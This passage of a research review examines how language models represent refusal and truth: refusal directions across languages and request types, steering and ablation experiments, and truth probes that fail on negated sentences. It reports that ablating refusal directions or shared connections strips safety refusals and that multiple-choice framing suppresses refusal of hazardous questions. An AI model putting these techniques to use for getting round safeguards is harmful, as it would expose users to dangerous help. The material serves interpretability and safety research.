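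Aziz and colleagues recalibrated a separate classifier in this way. For each language they chose the threshold with the highest F1 on a few labelled prompts:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP counts harmful prompts that the classifier catches, FP harmless prompts that it flags, and FN harmful prompts that it misses. One or two examples of each kind often improved F1 on new prompts. With so few examples, the high-resource direction with a new threshold usually beat a direction estimated from the target language. Directions from the target language improved with more examples, which supports the view that noise harmed Ivanova's Bashkir and Tajik directions.

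A better threshold in a separate classifier does not make the model refuse, so Aziz and colleagues used a classifier built from ten directions instead of one to decide when to intervene. When the classifier labelled a prompt harmful, they added the high-resource direction, and when it labelled a prompt harmless, they removed it. With 32 examples of each kind per language, the refusal rate in the low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful prompts and from 9.9% to 12.7% for harmless ones. Without those examples, the method still helped Qwen and Gemma but made Llama worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

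The remaining failures differed by model. In Gemma, the classifier had missed the harm in 94% of them. In Qwen, it had recognised the harm in 68% of them, but the model answered even after the researchers added the direction. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 84% of harmful prompts, but Qwen still did not refuse 52% of all harmful prompts after the addition. These cases don't fit the simple explanation that the model needs only a lower threshold.

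The title *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* overstates the paper's evidence. Its prompts come from PolyRefuse and its extension, so differences in style or subject may help separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) argues that representations of harm do degrade in lower-resource languages when the harmless prompts are harder to tell from harmful ones. *Minionese*, which uses matched pairs of prompts, falls between these positions. Probes could detect harm in all but the very lowest-resource languages, where a few failures occurred because the model did not register the harm.

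### Where Sarvam-30B detects harm

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* gives the clearest evidence that a model can share its recognition of harm across languages and still refuse more in some languages than in others. Kompella and Mahajan studied Sarvam-30B in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. They used 100 harmful prompts, each with a benign counterpart, so differences in style are less of a concern than in PolyRefuse.

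For each language, they computed a harm direction, the difference in means between harmful and benign prompts. Near the middle of the network, the English direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with those of the Indian languages, which had a similarity of 0.95 with one another. That part of the network also held the least information about a prompt's language. A probe identified the language with 99.6% accuracy near the start, 40% in the middle and 96% at the end, compared with 17% for guessing. The distance between harmful and benign prompts was 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, much like the weaker scores Aziz and colleagues found.

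Kompella and Mahajan then took the model's activations at the point where it gave its verdict and compared those for refusals with those for compliance. The difference grew towards the last layers and was almost perpendicular to the harm direction throughout, with a cosine no larger than 0.10. They note that Zhao and colleagues (2025) had already found harmfulness and refusal to be separate.

The intervention results complicate the conclusion that harm detection transfers but refusal does not. Adding the harm direction at every step of the answer made the model refuse 65% of the harmful prompts it had answered in the Indian languages (95% confidence interval 50% to 78%). It made the model refuse 4% of benign prompts, and adding a random direction of the same length made it refuse about 13% of the harmful ones. Adding the direction computed from refusals and compliances did not reliably produce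 refusals.

The harm direction in Sarvam-30B meets the definition of a refusal direction, since it comes from harmful and harmless prompts and changing it changes refusal. The perpendicular direction describes what the model's activations look like when it refuses, and may be more a result of the decision to refuse than a cause of it. Much of the apparent conflict between this study and Aziz and colleagues' comes from using "refusal direction" for different things.

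How a model gets from detecting harm to refusing seems to vary by language. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised parts, called experts. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use was most closely related to harm. English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language in the middle of the network, but only zero to two in the last layer. This could explain why the model refuses more in some languages than in others, although it is only a correlation.

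Kompella and Mahajan also caution that their account may depend on Sarvam-30B reasoning in writing before it answers. When it responds to prompts in Indian languages, 90% to 95% of the characters in that reasoning are ones found on a standard English keyboard. The harm directions may align because the model reasons largely in English. Its developers also built it to handle these languages, so the result may not hold for a language like Bashkir in Qwen.

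### African languages

Oppong and colleagues studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, which general-purpose models handle much less well. They used literal and culturally adapted prompts to test whether safety fails because models miss local references or because even plain translations do not activate the English refusal direction. They reported the share of that direction retained for each of the 12 pairings of these languages with Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5. Cultural adaptation changed the share by about three percentage points at most. The literal and adapted versions also produced almost the same difference in means, with cosines of 0.95 or higher. If literal translations fail almost as badly as adapted prompts, local references can't explain much of the failure.

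In six of the 12 pairs, the retained share was negative for literal prompts, meaning that harmful prompts scored slightly lower on average along the English direction than harmless ones. This conflicts with Aziz and colleagues' results more seriously than a low share would, because a small positive gap could still separate the prompts well if the scores varied little, while a negative gap puts the group means in the wrong order. For example, Oppong and colleagues found negative shares for Amharic in both Llama and Qwen, while Aziz and colleagues found scores well above chance in every low-resource language.

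The methods differ enough that both results could be right. Oppong and colleagues used a direction from English alone and compared all the models at the same layer. Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages and chose each model's layer by how strongly it affected refusal. The two studies also used prompts from different datasets. Oppong and colleagues note that models split Amharic words into many small tokens, which may distort the activations before any safety mechanism acts. They also made no interventions, so a low retained share does not show that the English direction would fail to cause refusals.

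Native speakers who read the outputs found that Mistral answered one harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so a lack of understanding can't explain that answer. But they also found that the models repeated themselves, copied the prompts and switched languages, and that some produced corrupted text in Amharic.

In *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, Faruna (2026) derived a direction from English prompts alone and used it to push activations towards refusal in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa. In Llama-3.1-70B, the refusal rate for harmful prompts rose by 96 to 100 percentage points in all four languages. However, Faruna did not measure how often that model then refused harmless requests, and Llama-3-8B refused nearly all of them under the same method. The best-controlled result is for Igala in Mistral-7B, where refusals of harmful prompts rose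 by 75 points and the model refused only 6% of harmless ones. In Yoruba, the same model's refusals of harmful prompts rose by 25 points.

Faruna proposes that transfer works best when a model already refuses between 10% and 65% of harmful prompts in a language, and attributes weak results below 15% to a ceiling effect. But a ceiling effect normally means there is little room left to improve, and a model that refuses 14% of prompts could still gain 86 points. His own results don't fit the proposed range either, since Qwen refused only 2% of harmful Igala prompts before the intervention and gained 49 points. Some of the Llama-3-8B gains are also impossible if they were measured from the reported baselines. The refusal rate in Igbo, for example, starts at 30% and rises by 80 points, which would make 110%.

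Faruna also reports that the English direction fails in Arabic in every model, and attributes this to a different geometry. Wang and colleagues found no such exception among their 14 languages. Faruna reports a baseline refusal rate of 11% for Qwen2.5-7B on harmful Arabic prompts, whereas Aziz and colleagues found 82.5% with their own prompts and judge. Such a large gap suggests a problem with the prompts or the measurement, so Faruna's Arabic result is weak evidence about geometry.

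A model can look safer in a language simply because it writes that language badly, and this problem affects most of these studies. In a manual check of 128 outputs, 92% of the 70-billion-parameter model's apparent refusals in Yoruba and 84% in Igala were genuine, but most of those from the smaller models were statements that the model was unsure of the language. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found a similar pattern in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in four lower-resource languages. Refusals stayed near 25%, while failures to produce a usable answer rose from 8.2% to 22.0%.

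### Recognition or decision?

The ability to refuse transfers across languages better than refusal rates suggest. Directions from well-resourced languages caused refusals in Bashkir, Tajik and the low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues studied, although the models seldom refused in several of these languages without intervention. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, found further evidence by studying connections between neurons instead of directions. They identified small sets of connections that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B use for refusals in both English and another language. Disabling these shared connections raised the rate of harmful answers on one set of prompts from 31% to 53% in Llama and from 33% to 92% in Qwen. Disabling the same number of random connections changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

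Recognition of harm also carries over, but it is weaker in lower-resource languages. In Sarvam-30B, the harm directions for Indian languages lie about 26 degrees from the English one. *Minionese* measures angles between sets of directions instead of single directions, and finds angles of 85 to 90 degrees in its lowest-resource group, which means close to no overlap. Aziz and colleagues' result falls between these, since harm is still detectable but scores are often too low to trigger a refusal.

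In the middle of this range, recognising harm leads less reliably to refusal, so Wang and colleagues' explanation, that models separate harmful and harmless prompts poorly outside English, is incomplete. At the bottom of the range their explanation may well be right, though it is hard to tell a model that does not recognise harm from one that barely understands the request. Transfer also runs mostly one way. A direction extracted from English can cause or remove refusals in Bashkir, but researchers cannot yet extract a working direction from Bashkir. There are so few refusals in Bashkir that it is unclear whether the model has a separate direction for them.

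## Refusal across kinds of request and reasons for refusing

The experiments with other languages changed the wording of harmful requests but not the reason for refusing them. Chatbots also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. They may be unable to transcribe a recording, the user may have left out half the question, or the person the user asks about may not exist. They sometimes refuse harmless requests by mistake too, such as a question about how to annihilate bed bugs.

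The usual refusal direction covers few of these cases. Researchers generally compute it from openly harmful prompts, such as those in AdvBench, and ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The two groups differ in harmfulness, subject and style as well as in whether the model refuses them, and testing the direction on more prompts of the same sort does not show which difference it reflects.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

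*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares refusal directions from 11 sets of prompts in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six sets contain requests that a model should decline for safety or policy reasons, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Four come from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply carry out. The requests in these four sets treat the model as a person, require an ability it lacks, leave out necessary information or are too ambiguous to answer. The last set comes from XSTest, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. The paper labels this set "over-refusal", but according to its appendix, the prompts to be refused come from XSTest's unsafe requests, so this direction probably does not represent mistaken refusals.

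For each category, the researchers computed a direction as the difference in means between 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 benign ones. Directions computed from different samples of the same category had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.95, so sampling noise explains little of the large variation between categories. In Gemma, the directions for hate speech and crime were almost parallel (0.92), while those for incomplete requests and XSTest were almost perpendicular (−0.06).

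Two of the sets contain general safety refusals, one from CoCoNot and one from WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and benign prompts. Their directions differ sharply in how close they are to the non-safety ones:

| Kind of request | Cosine with WildGuardMix safety direction | Cosine with CoCoNot safety direction |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Help with crimes | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Treats the model as a person | 0.23 | 0.59 |
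| Incomplete | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Too ambiguous to answer | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Needs an ability the model lacks | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The choice of benign prompts may explain much of this gap. The researchers took them from WildGuardMix for every set except XSTest. A direction computed from CoCoNot prompts therefore includes whatever distinguishes CoCoNot from WildGuardMix in general, and all five CoCoNot directions share that component. Suppose two directions are t + u and t + v, where t is the difference between the datasets, u and v are specific to each kind of refusal, and all three are perpendicular and equally long. Then

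cos(t + u, t + v) = |t|² / (|t|² + |u|²) = 0.5

Two kinds of refusal with nothing in common would have a cosine of 0.5, the middle of the range the paper calls typical (0.4 to 0.6).

The researchers checked whether subject matter could explain the differences between directions. They sorted the prompts into 18 subjects and found that every kind of refusal covered many of them. They also rewrote prompts to invite a different kind of refusal on the same subject, then added the resulting directions to Gemma's activations. For safety prompts rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals citing its limitations rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewritings changed the count by at most seven, so the experiment gives little support for the claim that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing.

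### Adding and removing the eleven directions

Adding almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse most prompts. The researchers used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that each model initially refused half of each kind. Ten of the directions raised refusals to at least 88% of harmful prompts and 85% of harmless ones in all three models. The eleventh, the direction for incomplete requests, had no clear effect in Qwen.

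The paper concludes that the directions act as one control knob for refusal. However, a model that refuses nearly everything looks the same whichever direction caused this. At an intermediate steering strength in Gemma, the share of harmless prompts refused varied by direction, from 38% to 82%.

The directions also affected the reasons the models gave for refusing, but the effect varied by model. When the researchers added the direction derived from requests that treat the model as a person, all of Gemma's refusals cited a lack of ability. For example, when asked about stealing from an old lady, Gemma said that an AI cannot steal. Llama's most common reason under the same direction was safety.

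Ablation distinguishes the kinds of refusal more clearly. After the researchers ablated a safety-derived direction in Gemma, the model still refused no more than 15% of the prompts it had previously refused in any safety set, compared with 34% to 45% in the four non-safety sets. Non-safety refusals therefore depend partly on something outside the safety direction, but more than half of them also disappeared, which suggests that the two kinds share a substantial component.

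The researchers looked for that component with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features. They listed the 1,000 features most associated with each kind of refusal at three layers. At the earliest layer, any two lists shared between 787 and 973 features. The paper also reports that all 11 lists shared 878 features, which is impossible if two of them shared only 787. The overlap may partly come from the shared benign prompts, since rarely firing on those prompts helps a feature rank high in nearly every list.

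### Recognising harm and refusing

The usual contrast compares harmful prompts that a model refuses with harmless prompts that it answers, so it changes harmfulness and refusal together. Adding and subtracting the mean for harmless prompts that the model refuses separates the two changes:

harmful refused − harmless answered = (harmful refused − harmless refused) + (harmless refused − harmless answered)

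Only harmfulness varies in the left bracket, and only refusal varies in the right bracket. If harmfulness moves activations by 4 along one axis and refusal moves them by 2 along a perpendicular axis, the usual direction is (4, 2). Its cosine similarity is 0.89 with the harmfulness axis and 0.45 with the refusal axis, so a direction found this way can mostly represent harmfulness.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports evidence of this in Gemma. The researchers computed the usual direction from XSTest and compared it with directions from a separate, much larger pool of prompts. Its cosine similarity was 0.70 with the direction from the usual contrast in that pool, but only 0.39 with the direction from contrasting harmless prompts that the model refused with harmless ones it answered. When they took the reference direction from the larger pool instead, the similarities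 were 0.92 and 0.10. They conclude that the usual direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and benign prompts and does not represent refusal in general.

Two other results from the same experiment complicate this conclusion. The direction separating harmful prompts the model refused from harmful prompts it answered had a cosine of 0.68 with the XSTest direction, almost as high as the usual contrast. Both groups are harmful, so the usual direction must also reflect something about refusal, unless the model represented the answered prompts as less harmful. The direction for mistaken refusals is also unreliable. The XSTest version, which rests on only 23 refused prompts, had a cosine of 0.15 with the version from the larger pool, so mistaken refusals may have no common direction for the usual one to match.

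Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by token position in the prompt. Chat models receive each request inside a template, which adds a few tokens after the user's last word. At the last token of the request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, while at the template tokens that follow, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. Whether a request was harmful did not always match whether the model refused it.

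Removing the template tokens lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2-7B, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3-8B and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2-7B. This suggests that the tokens contribute to refusal, but the rate may also have fallen because the models saw no prompts like these in chat training.

Interventions provided stronger evidence. Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse, but the two had opposite effects in a test that the researchers call reply inversion, so they cannot be two estimates of the same thing. A direction can cause refusals by making a request seem harmful or by acting on the refusal itself, and counting refusals is not enough to distinguish the two. The harm direction that caused refusals in Sarvam-30B may have done so by making requests seem harmful.

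### Refusing for lack of knowledge

If the usual direction mixes harm with refusal, refusals unrelated to harm are a cleaner test of what all refusals have in common. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four prompts, each with a common topic and nearly the same wording. In one set, all four prompts ask for a phone number. The first asks for the number of a character in an invented novel, which a model should decline because it cannot know the answer. The second asks for a named neighbour's number, which it should decline to protect her privacy. The other two are controls that the model can answer, and ask for the numbers of the Library of Congress and a building's management office.

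The researchers used Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, plus a version of each that they had trained further to make both kinds of refusal. They kept a set of prompts only if all six models refused the two prompts that should be refused and answered both controls. They then computed one direction from the knowledge refusals and their controls, and another from the safety refusals and their controls.

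At the layer where the two directions were closest, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in the six models. In two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, it was 0.78 and 0.72. To measure how much the directions share, Son and colleagues split each one into a part along the line halfway between them and a perpendicular remainder. The part along the line, which is shared, had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, and the remainder had a length of 0.32 to 0.39.

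These lengths sound like further evidence, but they follow directly from the cosine c:

shared part = √((1 + c)/2)  remainder = √((1 − c)/2)

A cosine of 0.70 gives a "shared part" of 0.92 and a remainder of 0.39. Even two perpendicular directions would have a shared part of 0.71, so 0.92 is weaker evidence of overlap than it looks. The cosine is the better measure, and it indicates considerable but incomplete overlap.

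Matched wording removes many of the differences that affect the 11 categories, but it may introduce another. In the phone number example, both refusals concern a named individual and both controls concern an institution. The instructions for generating controls favoured public institutions for both kinds of prompt, so part of the common direction could represent the difference between individuals and institutions. As evidence that shared templates did not explain the similarity, the researchers showed that activations were less similar between the two kinds of refusal than between the two kinds of control. That check does not rule out a difference between refusals and controls that both pairs share.

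Probes transferred better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than the reverse. A probe trained to tell safety refusals from their controls classified knowledge refusals and their controls with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on knowledge refusals and their controls reached only 58% to 63% on the safety set, compared with 50% for guessing. The gap remained when the researchers reversed the order of the extra training. They suggest that safety refusals rely more heavily on the shared mechanism. The knowledge probe may instead have learned to detect invented names, which would not help it with a real neighbour. A shift in scores between the two kinds of prompt could also lower accuracy, and the study does not report AUROC for these transfers.

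Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. In the last layer of the further-trained Llama, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two directions separated words about availability from words about law and privacy. The component specific to knowledge refusals also became prominent only in the last layers. But the gap between the probes was already present in early layers, so the model seems to represent the two kinds of refusal differently well before the wording differs. The results support a late difference in wording more strongly than they support the proposed order.

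### When several directions work

Even within safety refusals, a single direction may not be the whole mechanism. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation to search for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They looked for cones, which contain every direction of the form

r = λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λₙvₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

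The vectors v₁ to vₙ are perpendicular to one another. The weights must be non-negative, which ensures that every direction in the cone strengthens refusal when added. The researchers tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and measuring how often harmful requests succeeded after ablating each direction. They found working cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

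A five-dimensional cone does not necessarily mean that a model uses five separate signals. Suppose a toy model adds the two coordinates of an activation and refuses if the total exceeds 6. A harmful prompt at (4, 4) has a total of 8. Ablating the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 4), and ablating (0, 1) leaves (4, 0), so either prevents the refusal, as does ablating any direction between them. An experimenter would find a two-dimensional cone, although the model responds only to the sum, which is a single direction. This explanation is less convincing for five dimensions, because removing one of five equal coordinates leaves 80% of the total and would stop only refusals close to the threshold.

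Different directions may also work because they trigger the same opening words, as a study of refusals for lack of knowledge suggests. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, looked at factual questions to which Qwen3-1.7B gave confident wrong answers. He found three candidate refusal directions, one with a probe, one with a sparse autoencoder and one by direct optimisation. They were 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet adding any of them made most of the wrong answers begin like refusals, typically with the word "As". Only about a third went on to become actual refusals. Kazei got the same proportion by forcing the model to start its answers with those words, without changing its activations.

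In this small model, three different directions may share little beyond making the same opening words more likely. But the amount of control varied by model. In Gemma 2 2B, 87% of refusal openings became full refusals under a strong intervention, but only 30% to 40% did under weaker ones. Studies that judge refusal by its first words could therefore count directions that affect only the start of an answer as refusal directions.

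### Multiple-choice questions

If refusal depends on how an answer begins, a question's format could matter as much as its subject. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They gave both models the original questions and open-ended versions without the options. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even when they usually refused the open-ended version of the same question. Their accuracy on the multiple-choice version was also unrelated to how often they refused the open-ended one.

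The researchers computed a refusal direction from a different set of prompts and measured its cosine similarity with the activations for each WMDP question. For questions that Llama usually refused, the similarity averaged 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form and about 0.035 in multiple-choice form, compared with about 0.03 for benign prompts and about 0.34 for openly harmful ones. Llama therefore refused these open-ended questions most of the time even though they scored only a third as high as typical harmful prompts. The difference between formats was much smaller in Qwen, which refused few of the questions in any form.

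The options were not the main cause. An instruction to reply with only a letter reduced the probability that Llama would begin with "I", the usual first word of its refusals, from about 0.5 to 0.05. That drop alone is weak evidence about safety, since such an instruction should make any first word other than an option letter unlikely. The lower cosine is more informative because it was measured inside the model, not in its output. But Epifantsev and colleagues did not measure a separate harmfulness direction, so Llama may still have recognised the questions as hazardous.

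They also disabled the parts of Llama that contributed most to choosing an answer letter, to test whether choosing an answer competes with refusing. The probability of the refusal word rose from under 1% to about 5%, while disabling random parts from the same layers had little effect. This is some evidence of competition, but the correct letter still had a probability of about 64%. Refusals did not return in Qwen.

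### How much of the unity comes from the data

In Gemma-2-9B, the choice of prompts strongly affects how similar the directions for different kinds of refusal appear. The direction for requests beyond the model's abilities had a cosine of 0.30 with the safety direction from WildGuardMix and 0.69 with the one from CoCoNot. Using matched prompts, Son and colleagues found a cosine of 0.71 between the directions for safety refusals and lack-of-knowledge refusals in the same model. The two studies chose their layers differently, and lacking an ability is not quite the same as lacking knowledge. But the WildGuardMix and CoCoNot figures come from the same study and layer, so the model and method cannot explain the difference between them.

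The effect of ablation depends just as much on which prompts the direction comes from. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tests this on Qwen-7B, using a pool of prompts from all 11 categories. Ablating a direction from one set of WildGuardMix prompts stopped 12.5% of the model's refusals, while ablating a direction from another set of 32 harmful and 32 benign WildGuardMix prompts stopped 87.1%. The researchers had filtered the second set using the dataset's record of which responses were refusals.

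The paper's main table lists that 87.1% as the result for a direction that mixes all 11 categories, and the researchers treat it as evidence of a shared core. According to the appendix, however, the mixed directions stopped an average of only 35.0% of refusals in Qwen, 37.9% in Llama and 45.8% in Gemma. In Qwen, five mixed directions built from different samples stopped between 16.8% and 63.8% of refusals. The evidence for a shared core is therefore weaker than the main table suggests.

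Refusals seem to share a single trigger largely because experiments have tested only one kind. A method that compares harmful requests with ordinary instructions will find a direction related to harm, whether or not the model declines other requests for the same reason. There is stronger evidence that the model produces different kinds of refusal through a common step. Directions found from very different requests can cause refusal, and removing a safety direction also stops many refusals unrelated to safety. The cross-language experiments used only harmful requests, so they do not show whether a refusal for lack of knowledge transfers from English to Thai.

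## Truth across factual topics and negated sentences

Researchers studied transfer from the start in their work on truth, whereas they first found refusal directions with one kind of request and only later tried others. A probe that separates true statements about cities from false ones may have learned something about truth or only something about cities, so researchers test it on another subject. Negation is a harder test because adding "not" reverses a statement's truth but leaves almost every other word in place.

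### From number comparisons to Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark wrote sets of short statements from fixed templates. One set places cities in countries ("The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine"), another translates Spanish words, and two compare numbers, one with "larger than" and the other with "smaller than". Other sets add "not" to the statements about cities and Spanish words, or join two statements about cities with "and" or "or". Marks and Tegmark kept the statements simple so that the models they tested, the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, would very probably have learned which were true.

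Marks and Tegmark first looked for where a model represents whether a statement is true. They gave it the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, replaced its activations, one position at a time, with those from the same sentence about Toronto, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "false" to "true". Replacing activations at the end of the sentence had a large effect, so they trained their probes on activations from there. Most later studies also use the last token's activations.

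Probes trained on one set generally worked on the others in the two larger models. For example, probes trained only on number comparisons classified Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy. Transfer was weaker in the 7-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models mostly represent surface features of a sentence, while large ones also represent abstract properties such as truth. Larger models also know more facts, but that alone does not explain why one direction works across more topics.

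Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer further. The researchers' explanation is that some feature other than truth goes with true statements in one set and false statements in the other. They give "close association" as an example. Beijing and China are closely associated, which predicts truth in "Beijing is in China" and falsehood in "Beijing is not in China", so a probe trained on both kinds of sentence cannot use association to tell true from false.

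Marks and Tegmark also considered whether the probes detect likely text instead of true text. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the correlation between a statement's truth and its probability was 0.85 for statements about cities but −0.63 for negated statements about cities. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets where truth and probability are negatively correlated, so the truth probes must use something other than probability.

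Their interventions show that changing a model's verdict is not enough to establish that a direction represents truth. They added a direction to the activations for false translations and measured how far the model's verdict moved, where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model accepted the false statements as confidently as true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-in-means direction from the cities set scored 0.77. A difference-in-means direction for likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, although it classified truth poorly on several sets. It may have worked because the likely translations are almost always the true ones.

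### The word "not"

A few months earlier, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had shown in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that truth probes can fail badly on negated sentences. They trained probes on LLaMA 30B, a base model from Meta, using Azaria and Mitchell's method, in which each probe is a small neural network rather than a single direction. The training data covered several subjects, including animals, companies and chemical elements. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, a subject left out of training. On negated scientific facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

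Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, so that it covered both the relevant facts and negation. Accuracy on negated scientific facts still rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not in others.

This could mean that the model has no general representation of truth, or that it has one and the probes missed it because an easier signal was available.

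### A direction that changes sign

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, argue for the second possibility. They describe truth in Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two directions. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in every sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones. They approximate a statement's activation as

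a ≈ μ + τt_G + τpt_P

Here μ is the average activation for the statement's topic and sentence type, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Bürger and colleagues choose the t_G and t_P that minimize the total squared error.

A toy example shows how a probe trained on affirmative sentences reverses on negated ones. If t_G is (2, 0), t_P is (0, 3) and every average is zero, then true and false affirmative sentences differ along t_G + t_P, or (2, 3). A difference-in-means probe therefore scores each activation by adding twice its first coordinate to three times its second.

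| Statement | Activation | Score along (2, 3) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (2, 3) | 13 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−2, −3) | −13 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (2, −3) | −5 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−2, 3) | 5 | −2 |

The probe sorts both affirmative sentences correctly and both negated ones incorrectly, so its AUROC is 1 on the first pair and 0 on the second. Its output still contains information about the truth of the negated pair, since reversing its answers there would make both correct. The direction (1, 0), which is parallel to t_G, sorts all four sentences correctly.

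Whether the probe reverses depends on the lengths of the two directions. Along t_G + t_P, a true negated statement scores

(t_G − t_P) · (t_G + t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_P is longer than t_G, as in the toy example, the score is negative and the probe labels true negated sentences false and false ones true. If the two are equally long, the probe performs at chance on negated sentences. If t_G is longer, the probe works on them even though its training data included none.

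The equation also shows why training on both affirmative and negated statements helps. If a share w of the training statements are negated, the difference in means points along t_G + (1 − 2w)t_P. With equal numbers of each kind, t_P cancels and only t_G remains. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements to about 16,000 affirmative ones, a share of 3%, which would leave 93% of t_P in place. Their neural networks could learn more complicated rules than a difference in means, but 550 negated statements may still have been too few.

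Bürger and colleagues tested the two directions on topics they had not used to fit them. The general direction, t_G, separated true from false with an AUROC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated sentences. The polarity-sensitive direction had an AUROC near 1 for affirmative sentences and near 0 for negated ones, as in the toy example. Their classifier, which uses t_G and adjusts its threshold according to whether a sentence is negated, was 93.9% accurate on unseen topics. Logistic regression, the standard method for training linear probes, reached 94.6% on the same balanced data, so the gain on new topics came from balancing the data, not from the new method. The new classifier did better on sentences with "and" and "or", which neither method saw in training.

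The two directions do not capture everything that separates true statements from false ones. After Bürger and colleagues removed both from the training activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it did not generalize to other topics. The model apparently also has features that track truth within a single topic, and a probe trained only on that topic will pick them up.

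The title is broader than these experiments support. Bürger and colleagues found similar pairs of directions in several model families and good transfer to German. They acknowledge that other sentence types could reveal more dimensions and that they did not test whether the directions affect what a model writes. A later study that Bürger co-authored, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), found that many truth probes failed when a model played a character with false beliefs.

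### From early layers to late ones

*Truth is Universal* bases its account mainly on layer 12 of a 32-layer model. The researchers chose that layer because true and false statements were furthest apart there. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at every layer of four small Llama and Gemma chat models. Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also has 32 layers.

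From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated versions, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, then rose in the middle layers until the probe separated true statements from false ones well. The choice of layer therefore determines whether the probe appears to reverse under negation or to capture a general truth direction.

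The lengths of t_G and t_P account for this. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and t_G about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and by layer 16 t_G had pulled ahead. If the two directions are perpendicular, which they nearly are in Bürger and colleagues' data, the variation each explains is proportional to its squared length. The cosine similarity between the true–false axis for affirmative sentences and the one for negated sentences is then

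cos = (|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

This gives about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in plots of Llama-2-13B, where the axes for cities and negated cities pointed in opposite directions in early layers, then were at right angles, and finally aligned.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes one stage of the model's processing, not a general fact about truth directions. That seems right about the equal prominence of the two directions, which occurs only in the layers around 12. Their conclusion does not undermine the method for finding t_G, because balanced training data cancels t_P at any layer where the equation holds. The changing lengths suggest that the model first represents something like an association between the words, then combines it with the negation a few layers later.

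Depth cannot explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, however, because they probed LLaMA 30B at layers 52, 56 and 60 of 60, well past the depth where the newer models recovered. Either the older model never recovers, or the problem lay in their probes and sentences. Marks and Tegmark describe the statements in these earlier datasets as confusing, and wrote their own partly for that reason.

### Do more capable models represent truth more consistently?

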